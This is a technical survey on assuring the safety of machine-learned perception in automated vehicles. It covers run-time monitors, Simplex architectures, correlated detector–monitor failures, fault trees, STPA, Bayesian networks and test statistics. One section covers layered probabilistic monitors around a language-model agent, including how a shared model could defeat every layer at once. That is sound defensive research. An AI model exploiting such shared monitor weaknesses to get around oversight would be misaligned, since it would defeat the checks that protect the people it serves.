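| Monitor | The sensors work, and obstacles are stationary | It rejects every command that could make the car's state unrecoverable before the next check |
| Switch | None | It passes on a proposed command only if the monitor has accepted it, and otherwise passes on the fallback's |
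| Fallback | The state is recoverable, and the road is dry enough for full braking | It stops the car before the obstacle |

Let $M$, $W$ and $B$ be the failures of the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and let $f^I$ be the failure of the whole car's assumptions about its sensors, the obstacles and the road. The contract method gives

$$\text{hazard} = f^I \lor M \lor W \lor B.$$

The learned component makes no guarantee that it could violate, so it does not appear in the tree, and every other component is a single point of failure. The earlier tree for the pedestrian detector was $D \land (M \lor B)$, but a detector without a contract may be wrong at any time, so $D$ drops out and leaves $M \lor B$. With the earlier failure rates of $10^{-2}$ for the monitor and $10^{-4}$ for the fallback, the hazard probability that engineers can claim rises from about $10^{-5}$ to about $10^{-2}$.

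If the safety argument assumes nothing about the network, the monitor and the fallback have to meet the whole safety objective by themselves. If the hazard is catastrophic, the FAA's rule against single failures also requires a backup for each of them. Engineers who want to count a good detector's performance toward the objective have to give the detector a contract, probably a probabilistic one. They then need to know how often the detector and the monitor fail together.

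### A monitor that uses the learned component's output

Perception Simplex, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, applies the idea to obstacles that a learned driving system misses. Its safety layer searches for obstacles with a conventional algorithm that groups the points measured by a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

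$$y \geq kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose $k$ is 0.01 and $b$ is 0.2 metres. The algorithm then detects an obstacle half a metre tall from 30 metres away. With the braking and the two checks per second from above, the car can safely drive at about 16 metres per second. For obstacles only 0.3 metres tall, the distance falls to 10 metres and the speed to about 8 metres per second. The lowest obstacle that the contract covers therefore sets the car's speed limit.

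When the learned layer misses such an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car. But the safety layer has no information about lanes, so it may also brake for an obstacle beside the car's path. A monitor that always stopped the car would be perfectly safe, which is why Miao and colleagues explicitly rule out that solution for their correction method. Synergistic Simplex reduces unnecessary stops by adding two links between the layers.

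The first link lets the learned layer replace a rejected command. The safety layer sends back the constraint that the command violated, such as the position of the obstacle, and requests a new command. It brakes only if the new command also fails the check. This does not weaken the guarantee, because the new command has to pass the same check as the first.

The second link is more controversial, because it lets the safety layer use the learned layer's output. Bansal and colleagues work out when this is acceptable from a graph that shows which functions use which outputs. Let $D$ be the learned obstacle detector that the safety layer backs up:

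- The safety layer must not use a learned function upstream of $D$, such as a step that prepares the images for it. One fault there could mislead both $D$ and the safety layer.
- It must not use a function downstream of $D$, because this would create a loop in the graph, which the analysis does not cover.
- It may use a function that has no path to or from $D$. Lane detection is the example in the paper.

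With the lane positions, the safety layer can brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, ease off the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes, and ignore the rest. Bansal and colleagues prove that the car remains safe if $D$ fails, as long as lane detection works. If lane detection fails, neither Perception Simplex nor the new system guarantees anything. Bansal and colleagues consider this acceptable because a car that misjudges its lane may drive into oncoming traffic anyway. In a fault tree, lane detection failure is already a cut set by itself, so the safety layer's new dependence on it adds no minimal cut set.

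The link can still make an accident more likely. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane detection fault directly causes an accident, $f_2$ the probability that a missed obstacle does if nothing intervenes, and $f_3$ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. If both learned functions have failed, the paper gives these probabilities of an accident:

| System | Formula | With $f_1 = 0.1$, $f_2 = 1$, $f_3 = 0.5$ |
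|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | $f_1$ | 0.1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | $f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$ | 0.55 |
| No safety layer | $f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2$ | 1 |

Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, which is true only if the two functions rarely fail together. The graph does not establish this, because two functions count as independent in it if neither uses the other's output, even if both use the same camera image. In the paper's test system, a single end-to-end driving model produces both outputs, so fog or a dirty lens could impair both at once.

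The main tests took place in the driving simulator CARLA, in daylight and clear weather. To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
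|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 seconds |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 seconds |

The lane information prevented most of the unnecessary stops. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both safety layers stopped the car and the run ended. The researchers tested the first link separately, in another simulator whose planner can accept constraints. The car found a way round the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs in that simulator.

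Ten runs without a collision are weak statistical evidence, so the claim of safety rests mainly on the proof. The proof holds when all sensors work and every obstacle either stands still or moves away from the car. It would not have covered the Tempe crash, because the woman was crossing the road.

### Rules for the network's output

A monitor can also check the network's outputs against written rules, without detecting obstacles itself. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents a framework for this called FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment). Engineers write the rules in signal temporal logic, which extends the notation used in the brake contracts to measured quantities and time limits. A program then turns each rule into a small monitor.

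Yang and Wang tested FAME in CARLA with YOLOv4, a neural network that detects objects in images. Under their rule, once the network has classified an object within 30 metres ahead as a pedestrian, it must detect that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, from which Yang and Wang calculate, with 95 percent confidence, that the true false-alarm rate is at most 3.6 percent per scenario. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of those 29, low sun hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised the alarm because someone the network had been tracking had disappeared.

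With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could be between about 79 and 99 percent. The study's design also partly guarantees the result, because Yang and Wang logged a failure when the network's output violated the same rule that the monitor checks.

In both misses, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered this. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. But a monitor on the road can't check this rule because it doesn't have the true label, so the rule would work only as a contract for testing the network. The monitor would have a similar problem with a pedestrian who first appeared during the glare, since it would have no earlier detection to compare with. A monitor that reads only the network's outputs can detect inconsistencies, but it has no evidence of a person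 the network never reported.

### Layers around a language-model agent

Some researchers want to put monitors around language-model agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out actions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of probabilistic contracts for this. It is a position paper with an argument and illustrative numbers but no experiments.

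Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a care-home robot told to visit three residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. The user layer checks the robot's plan against these instructions and the home's policies. The operational layer checks the surroundings once the robot has sensor data, so it might block a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer checks the robot's movements as they happen and stops it if a resident steps into its path. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are needed because the information for each check becomes available at a different time.

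For illustration they assume that the three guarantees hold with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The robot is safe only if all three hold. The additive rule from the previous section gives a lower bound of 0.77, and multiplying the probabilities as if the layers were independent gives 0.787. Bensalem and colleagues prefer to multiply conditional probabilities:

$$0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 = 0.857.$$

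Here 0.94 is the probability that the operational layer works if the user layer has worked, and 0.96 is the probability that the functional layer works if the other two layers have. These probabilities are higher than 0.90 and 0.92 because the user layer may already have removed the plans that would cause trouble later.

This gain requires the layers to fail on the same tasks. The first two factors mean that both layers work on 89.3 percent of tasks, so both must fail on 4.3 percent. The user layer fails on 5 percent of tasks, so the operational layer would have to fail on 86 percent of those. Shared failures raise the result here because a task needs every layer to work, so fewer tasks fail overall when the layers' failures overlap. Shared failures would lower the result if one layer were there to catch another's mistakes.

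One of the paper's formulas is also wrong. The formula adds the probabilities that two layers fail together to the additive bound. The paper presents the result, 0.830, as a lower bound on safety, but its exact calculation with the same figures gives 0.826. The formula gives an upper bound because it leaves out the case in which all three layers fail.

Even 0.857 would mean one task in seven is unsafe. Bensalem and colleagues also warn that a single weakness could defeat several layers if they all use the same language model. They suggest basing the functional layer on a physical model of the robot that shares no parameters with the language model.

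### When the detector and the monitor fail together

Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make a program reliable by having separate teams each write a version of it. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that even independently written versions can fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, because some inputs are harder than others for every team. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to versions written by different methods. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes, applies this work to automated vehicles and calls the correlation between failures the key factor in how much diversity helps.

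For a detector and its monitor, let $d(x)$ be the probability that the detector makes an error on inputs of type $x$, and $m(x)$ the probability that the monitor would miss an error there. If the two are independent within each type, then

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = E[d(x)\,m(x)] = E[d(x)]\,E[m(x)] + \mathrm{Cov}(d(x), m(x)),$$

where $E$ is the average over the inputs that occur in service. The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The covariance is positive if the monitor tends to be weak where the detector is weak, and negative if it tends to be strong there.

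Suppose the detector has a failure rate of $10^{-3}$ and the monitor one of $10^{-2}$. The product is $10^{-5}$. Now suppose that all the detector's errors fall in a hard 1 percent of inputs, such as images with low sun, and that it errs on 10 percent of these. If the monitor would miss 90 percent of errors on the same inputs, then

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = 0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 9 \times 10^{-4}.$$

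This is 90 times the product, and the monitor catches only one error in ten. Its average miss rate can still be $10^{-2}$ if it is almost perfect on the other 99 percent of inputs. The table compares it with two other monitors that have the same average.

| Miss rate on hard inputs | Miss rate on other inputs | Covariance | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | $10^{-5}$ |
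| 0.9 | 0.001 | $8.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | $9 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 0.001 | 0.0101 | $-9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

If engineers tested these monitors by planting artificial errors in randomly chosen images, all three would get the same score. They can tell the monitors apart only by testing them on the detector's own mistakes. Making the second monitor perfect on ordinary inputs would achieve nothing, because the detector makes no errors on them.

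The condition that causes a failure can also impair the fallback meant to handle it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a car that brakes to a stop when its steering control fails. A slippery road can impair both the steering and the brakes. In the Simplex example, if ice reduced the braking from 6 to 2 metres per second squared, the car would need 56 metres instead of 19 to stop from 15 metres per second. A monitor that still used the dry-road figure would switch far too late.

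### Testing monitors on the network's own mistakes

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation are within the range the system was designed for. The second compares simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third compares the network's internal signals with those from correct detections in training.

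They count the network as wrong on an image if it misses the runway or draws a box that does not overlap closely with the true one. One of their measures, the residual hazard, is the proportion of these images that a monitor fails to reject. Because this measure is based on the network's own mistakes, it reflects any weakness that the network and the monitor share, and engineers can use it without assuming that the two fail independently.

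Dario and colleagues also added fog, blur, noise and changes in brightness to the test images. The first monitor can't detect these changes because they don't affect the aircraft's position. The third monitor can share a weakness with the network, since it examines the signals behind each box that the network draws. If fog makes the network miss the runway completely, the network draws no box and the monitor has nothing to examine.

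*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) responds to this weakness with a monitor that compares the detector's internal signals with those of a separate foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. The monitor is meant to find missed people even when the detector's own signals look normal. This should reduce the covariance, although two networks that receive the same image can still both fail when glare hides a pedestrian.

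Tests of monitors also have to count false alarms. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores monitors for a driving detector on how much safety they add and how much they reduce the detector's availability.

### Different sensors and simpler checks

Supporters of run-time assurance can reply that a monitor should not use the same images as the learned component. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses this idea to reduce the amount of testing. Its target is at most $10^{-9}$ dangerous perception errors per hour. Testing a whole system to that level would take on the order of $10^9$ examples. But two independent systems that each fail with probability $3 \times 10^{-5}$ fail together with probability about $10^{-9}$, and engineers can test each separately with about $10^5$ examples.

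The paper admits that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidars. It argues that their errors are still roughly independent if engineers count missed objects and false detections separately, because bad weather tends to make a camera miss objects and a lidar report objects that are not there. This is plausible for light fog, but small exceptions matter at such low probabilities. Suppose that fog is present 0.1 percent of the time and that all the missed objects of both systems occur in it. Each system then misses 3 percent of objects in fog. Even if the misses are independent within the fog, the probability of a joint miss is

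$$0.001 \times 0.03^2 = 9 \times 10^{-7},$$

a thousand times the figure for independent systems. Separate tests of each system would not reveal this, because they never measure joint misses.

Paired tests can measure how often two detectors miss the same object. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) runs a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same recorded scenes and sorts objects by whether both detectors, only one or neither found them. The share that neither found is the joint miss rate. The study also separates the results by distance, because distant objects produce fewer lidar points and cover fewer pixels, although the two effects grow at different rates. Distance is therefore a possible common cause of misses, even in perfect weather.

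Some faults lie outside the sensors. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), software can delay or freeze sensor data before the system combines it, and a calibration fault can shift the positions the system calculates while each sensor appears healthy. Using different sensors provides little protection if they share the faulty software or calibration data.

The other reply is to give the monitor a different method as well as a different sensor. A geometric lidar check such as the one in Perception Simplex does not learn what pedestrians look like, so an unusual costume that fools a network does not affect it. Its weak points are obstacles too low for the height formula, moving obstacles and faulty lidar data. If the network's errors rarely coincide with these, the covariance will be small and may be negative.

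Engineers also know these weak points in advance, because the formula and its assumptions determine them. They can collect test scenes with low or moving obstacles and measure how often the network misses those obstacles. With a learned monitor, they would first have to discover which inputs it handles badly.

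## The view that fault trees miss how learned components fail

Some critics reject the fault tree itself as a description of learned components. They argue that a network can cause harm when nothing is broken, that the causes are matters of degree and so do not fit true-or-false events, and that accidents can happen even when every component meets its requirements. One example is a car whose camera network must detect a pedestrian beside a parked van, with the sun low ahead.

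### Harm with nothing broken

The main safety standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, which are deviations from the behaviour engineers specified. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW assessed its first car that lets the driver look away from the road, gives the example of a car driving into a pothole at full speed. This is not a malfunction if nobody required the car to slow down for potholes. The paper also criticises the idea in the standard that engineers should resolve every error they find. They can do that for a wiring fault, but thorough tests of a perception system will find more missed pedestrians however much engineers improve it.

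Engineers noticed the gap while revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018, according to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). A second standard, ISO 21448, now covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, summarise its model of how harm arises. A functional insufficiency can be in the specification, such as a detection range too short for the roads the car will use, or in performance, such as a detector that misses too many obstacles. The insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition in the scene activates it. The component then gives a wrong output, the car behaves hazardously, and someone may be hurt.

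In our example, the network's weakness with low-contrast images is the insufficiency and the sun is the triggering condition. The weakness is present on every trip, including the thousands on which the car drives perfectly.

ISO 21448 separates insufficiencies from faults because they need different remedies. BMW's framework treats them together, because keeping two sets of documents consistent takes effort and much of the development work is the same for both when a car has no attentive driver. Failure ports don't distinguish insufficiencies from faults either. The objection that fault trees miss how learned components fail is therefore fair when a tree's leaves are broken parts, but not when they are broken guarantees.

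### Causes that act by degree

Suppose tests of the network give these probabilities of missing the pedestrian:

| | No glare | Glare |
|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 0.1% | 1% |
| Half hidden by the van | 1% | 50% |

The network misses few pedestrians when only one condition is present, but many when both are. If glare affects 5 percent of encounters and a van affects 10 percent, independently, the network misses 0.48 percent of pedestrians. More than half of these misses occur in the 0.5 percent of encounters with both conditions.

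A simple fault tree with the events "glare" and "van" can't express this. An OR gate counts every pedestrian affected by either condition as missed, for a total of 14.5 percent. An AND gate gives 0.5 percent, which happens to be close to the right total, but it also implies that the network misses nobody on a street without parked vans. Even the table is crude, because a van can hide any share of a person and glare can be of any strength.

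Errors also differ in how long they last. Czarnecki and Kuwajima analyse a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 metres per second and plans to brake gently for 15 seconds. If the detector loses the vehicle for a moment, the car can brake harder afterwards. They calculate that interruptions to the braking can't cause a crash if they total less than 1.97 seconds, and that a crash of the highest severity class requires more than 3.57 seconds of interruption. A fault tree with the event "detector misses the vehicle" doesn't distinguish a lapse of 0.1 seconds from one of four seconds.

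They keep the fault tree but redefine its events to include duration. With time divided into steps of a tenth of a second, one event is "braking is interrupted in at least 19 of 150 steps", which is still either true or false. Their method then works backwards to the patterns of detection errors that could cause such an interruption, much as Păsăreanu and colleagues worked backwards to the weakest assumption. This gives a limit on how often the detector may produce such a pattern, which engineers could put directly into its contract.

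This makes the analysis somewhat pessimistic, because the event is defined by the total interruption time, regardless of when the interruptions occur. In one of the simulations, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to a crash at 6 metres per second. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same result.

### When every component meets its requirements

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents in which no component fails. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the engines when sensors in the legs detected landing. The sensors also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this signal, but the software's requirements did not include it, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

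Leveson and Thomas blame decomposition, the practice of analysing components separately and combining the results. This works only if components behave the same alone as they do in the system and don't affect one another through feedback. Fault trees also need events with meaningful probabilities, and in their view events involving software and people don't have them.

The same thing can happen in our car. Suppose the network is allowed to miss a pedestrian in at most one of any four consecutive images. To suppress false alarms, a tracker passes an object on to the planner only after the network has reported it in four images in a row. In the glare, the network misses the pedestrian in every fourth image. Both components meet their requirements, but the tracker never passes the pedestrian on to the planner.

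An STPA of the car would have four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards. Here a person dies because the car comes too close without braking.
2. Draw the control structure. The planner commands the brakes and receives feedback from the tracker.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. The planner might not command braking when it should, command it when it is dangerous, command it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or keep it up too long.
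4. Ask how each could happen. The planner might fail to brake because its picture of the road contains no pedestrian, and the analysts would trace this to the tracker's rule.

They might then require the tracker to pass on anything the network has reported in three of four images.

*Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study of a driverless vehicle, used STPA to identify 103 scenarios that could lead to a loss. Of these, 55 could involve triggering conditions as defined in ISO 21448. The others mostly concerned faults in control units or communication networks.

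Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. That is a strong claim from the method's own developers, and their handbook refers readers to presentations at MIT workshops for details. The results also depend on the analysts. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) wrote that STPA had no formal structure and that people applied it ad hoc, and he set out to change that. *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered parts but need reinterpreting for a control policy that a network has learned.

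Contracts handle the tracker well because they decompose the system but also check how the pieces fit together. In a refinement check, the model checker would find the run with every fourth image missing. No failure port is true on that run, so the engineers would learn that the design is wrong before they built a fault tree.

The check would have caught the Mars Polar Lander's flaw only if someone had written into the sensors' contract that they could send a false signal before landing. A contract guaranteeing a signal only after landing would have passed even though it was untrue. STPA might prompt an engineer to ask about the false signal, whereas a model checker takes the contract as given.

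### Adding insufficiencies to the tree

In 2022 Marc Zeller of Siemens added a new kind of event, called a deficiency, to the component fault tree, creating the component fault and deficiency tree. In his 2023 talk *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, he defines a deficiency as an insufficiency together with its triggering condition. A Siemens patent, *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024), describes one element of such a tree, in which an OR gate combines the component's failures and deficiencies. An AND gate then combines the OR gate's output with an event for the mitigation, such as a check meant to detect unreliable output.

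For the car's camera and network, let $F$ be a camera fault, $D_g$ a miss due to glare, $D_v$ a miss due to the van, and $M$ the failure of the check. Then

$$\text{pedestrian missed} = (F \lor D_g \lor D_v) \land M.$$

The minimal cut sets are $\{F, M\}$, $\{D_g, M\}$ and $\{D_v, M\}$. Engineers can see from these sets which deficiencies have no mitigation, and that the whole element depends on one check. The patent also provides for common cause deficiencies, which affect several components. Glare that blinds two cameras would be an example.

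The combination of glare and van needs its own deficiency, $D_{gv}$, with a probability of $0.005 \times 0.5 = 0.0025$ per encounter. Engineers who had tested the network with glare and with vans only separately would have no reason to add it. The number of combinations also soon becomes unmanageable as more conditions are added.

Siemens tried the method on a self-driving toy vehicle that uses a neural network to recognise objects. Its analysis covered two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. Zeller concludes that the method is feasible, but he lists the lack of any approach for quantifying deficiencies as an open point. According to the patent, engineers can assign probabilities to deficiencies and use the usual algorithms. The calculation works once engineers have those probabilities, but they still need a way to estimate them.

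Fuzzy cause trees, described in *SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees* (Herd, Kreutz and Trapp, 2025), account for differences of degree by replacing true and false with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Engineers can describe conditions in ordinary terms, such as "strong glare". *Fuzzy Cause Tree*, Fraunhofer IKS's description of the method, suggests combining the tree with random simulation to see which conditions matter most.

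Suppose "the glare is strong" is true to degree 0.7 and "the pedestrian is largely hidden" is true to degree 0.5. In the most common form of fuzzy logic, AND takes the smaller value and OR takes the larger, so the two statements joined by AND are true to degree 0.5. If the pedestrian moves further behind the van and the second degree rises to 0.8, the result rises to 0.7. The tree's output therefore reflects a gradual change that would not affect a Boolean tree until it crossed a threshold.

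But a degree of 0.7 describes how well the scene fits the words, not the probability that the network will miss a pedestrian. The network might miss 2 percent of pedestrians in such scenes or 60 percent. Engineers could use the tree to decide which conditions to work on first, but to compare the car with a safety objective, they would still need measured miss rates for the scenes that the degrees describe.

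### Replacing the gates with probability tables

The table of miss rates for glare and van is already a small part of a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. If $g$ stands for the glare and $v$ for the van, then

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) = \sum_{g,\,v} \Pr(\text{miss} \mid g, v)\,\Pr(g, v).$$

A gate is the special case of a table with only zeros and ones. Conditions can have more than two levels, and they can depend on one another. A fault tree could reproduce any single table by adding an event for each row, but the usual calculation would still treat glare and vans as independent.

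Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, add the requirement that every arrow point from cause to effect. This matters when engineers use the Bayesian network to choose a remedy. In one of their examples, a camera network performs best on images of medium brightness in any given weather. Overall, it misses fewer objects in bright images than in darker ones, but only because bright images mostly come from sunny days, when it does better anyway. A filter that brightens every image therefore raises the miss rate from 5.5 to 5.66 percent, while one that shifts images towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39 percent.

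Their main example has two sensors, each with its own recognition software, and a fusion step that combines their results. Sensor 1 has trouble with small or hidden objects, and sensor 2 with dense traffic or long distances. The fault tree treats these four conditions as independent, but in the Bayesian network, dense traffic and small size make an object more likely to be hidden. The network also models the fusion step as an imperfect AND gate, which misses an object in 95 percent of cases when both sensors miss it and in 0.01 percent when only one does.

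Gansch and colleagues then apply two standard importance measures for fault trees to both models. Birnbaum importance is the rate at which the probability of the top event $T$ changes with the probability of a condition $N$. Risk reduction worth is the factor by which the top event would become rarer without the condition:

$$\text{Birnbaum} = \frac{\partial \Pr(T)}{\partial \Pr(N)} \qquad\qquad \text{Risk reduction worth} = \frac{\Pr(T)}{\Pr(T \mid \neg N)}$$

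| Condition | Birnbaum, tree ($\times 10^{-4}$) | Birnbaum, network ($\times 10^{-4}$) | Risk reduction, tree | Risk reduction, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small object | 3.78 | 3.12 | 2.8 | 1.50 |
| Largely hidden object | 3.36 | 4.39 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| Dense traffic | 2.94 | 3.35 | Infinite | 3.59 |
| Distant object | 3.92 | 3.52 | Infinite | 2.31 |

Hidden objects rise from third place to first by the Birnbaum measure. The infinite values mean that every cut set of the tree contains dense traffic and a distant object, so the tree predicts no missed objects on an empty road. The Bayesian network predicts that the system would still miss objects there, though only about a quarter as often.

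The measures need adapting for the Bayesian network, however. In an ordinary tree with independent events, the failure rate observed when a condition is absent is also the rate engineers would get by removing the condition, but in the network the two rates can differ. The system's miss rate for objects that are not hidden at all is lower than its average by a factor of 2.49. Ensuring that no object was ever hidden would lower the average by a factor of only 1.97, because unhidden objects also tend to be larger and in lighter traffic. Gansch and colleagues therefore define a second version of the measure for deliberate changes.

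They can also show how much of an effect comes through each route. The route through sensor 2 alone accounts for 82 percent of the harm done by dense traffic, and the route through hidden objects and sensor 1 alone accounts for only 2 percent. Engineers worried about dense traffic should therefore improve sensor 2.

Gansch and colleagues invented the data for this example and leave validation on a real system to future work. The results show what the method can calculate and that a fault tree and a Bayesian network can rank the same conditions differently, but not whether either ranking would be right for a real car. Filling in the tables for a real car would also take a lot of data, because six conditions with four levels each have 4,096 combinations, and the dangerous ones may be the rarest.

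### Triggering conditions that nobody has listed

Suppose the network also tends to miss people under large umbrellas, and nobody has thought of umbrellas. They will have no event in the deficiency tree, no degree in the fuzzy tree and no node in the Bayesian network. STPA may lead analysts to ask why the planner has no information about a pedestrian, but someone still has to think of umbrellas as a possible cause.

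A Bayesian network learned from data does slightly better than the others. If the recordings include umbrellas, the measured miss rates include the misses umbrellas cause, even though nobody knows the cause. The total is then right as long as umbrellas are as common in service as in the recordings. But if umbrellas also cause the second sensor to miss, a network without a node for them will model the two sensors' misses as independent and underestimate how often both miss together.

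ISO 21448 recognises the problem and requires both evidence that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and monitoring after release (*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, 2025). It offers less guidance on finding those scenarios. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, writes that no mature method exists for systematically identifying triggering conditions.

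One approach is to look for errors that the current model can't explain. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) uses a Bayesian network and statistical tests to pick out scenes for experts to examine. The experts suggest conditions that might have caused the errors, add them to the network and test again. This method could well find the umbrellas, but only after the car has encountered enough of them.

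Another approach is to generate scenes. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (October 2026) describes a system that creates layouts for a simulator and flags those in which a vehicle's navigation software breaks a safety limit. The system can find dangerous arrangements of obstacles, such as a van and a pedestrian, that no engineer had imagined. But it describes scenes by the positions of objects, not by how they look, so it can't find failures caused by glare.

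### What a contract's assumption can hold

A contract's assumption can hold more of this than the critics allow. It can be any formula about the environment, so it can include combinations and degrees. Let $g$ be the strength of the glare on a scale from 0 to 1, and $h$ the share of the pedestrian that the van hides. The network's contract might assume

$$g + h \leq 1.$$

This allows strong glare when the pedestrian is visible, and a half-hidden pedestrian when the glare is weak, but not strong glare and a half-hidden pedestrian together. The failure port is still Boolean, so it has the same value for a sum of 1.01 as for 1.8. Engineers who need to distinguish the two can write several contracts with different limits, or attach miss rates to ranges of $g$ and $h$, as in a Bayesian network.

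The car still has to respond when the assumption fails. It could measure the glare and slow down, but it can't measure how much of a pedestrian is hidden if it hasn't detected the pedestrian. In strong sunlight, it would therefore have to slow down for every parked van.

An assumption can't name umbrellas if nobody has thought of them, but they still make one of the ports true. If the assumption lists only excluded conditions, such as glare and heavy rain, missing a pedestrian under an umbrella violates the network's guarantee. If it lists the only conditions allowed, and umbrellas are not among them, the umbrella violates the assumption. The type of list determines whether the network's supplier or the carmaker has to deal with the problem. In both cases the tree has a leaf for it, unlike a tree built from a list of known deficiencies.

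That leaf still needs a probability, and the tests behind it have to count every missed pedestrian, including those that nobody can explain.

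## Whether the required failure rates can be shown, and what standards accept

Engineers can assign a failure probability to a leaf of a fault tree only if they can show that the component achieves it. The most direct way to show this is to test the component and count its failures. If failures have to be very rare, the testing can take too long to be practical.

### How many tests without a failure?

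Suppose a component fails with probability $p$ each time the system needs it, and that these occasions, called demands, are independent. It gets through $n$ demands without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below $p$, testers need a test that a component with exactly that probability would pass at most one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

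The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. For a failure rate per hour, the same formula gives the number of hours.

| Limit | Where it applies | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ per demand | A proposed goal for train obstacle detection | 300 demands |
| $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation | Pai's sign detector | 15,000 operations |
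| $10^{-5}$ per hour | Major failure of an aircraft system | 300,000 hours |
| $10^{-7}$ per hour | Hazardous failure | 30 million hours |
| $10^{-9}$ per hour | Catastrophic failure | 3 billion hours |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take a century to fly that many hours, and the test would have to end before the aircraft could carry passengers.

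Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the component never fails during the test. A single failure raises the number of demands to about $4.7/p$, or 23,700 taxi operations for the sign detector. A component that only just meets the requirement will probably fail at least once. A component with half the permitted failure probability would complete 15,000 operations without a failure only 22 percent of the time, and one with a tenth of it would do so 74 percent of the time.

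Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered a majority vote among separately written versions of a program, but showing that the versions fail independently would take an equally impractical amount of testing.

### What earlier evidence can save

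Engineers usually know something about a component before they test it. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how much this knowledge helps, using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with earlier beliefs.

Suppose the engineers know nothing in advance and treat all failure rates as equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, the probability that the component survives another $s$ hours is

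$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

For $s = t$ this is one half. A year of perfect service therefore gives only an even chance of another perfect year.

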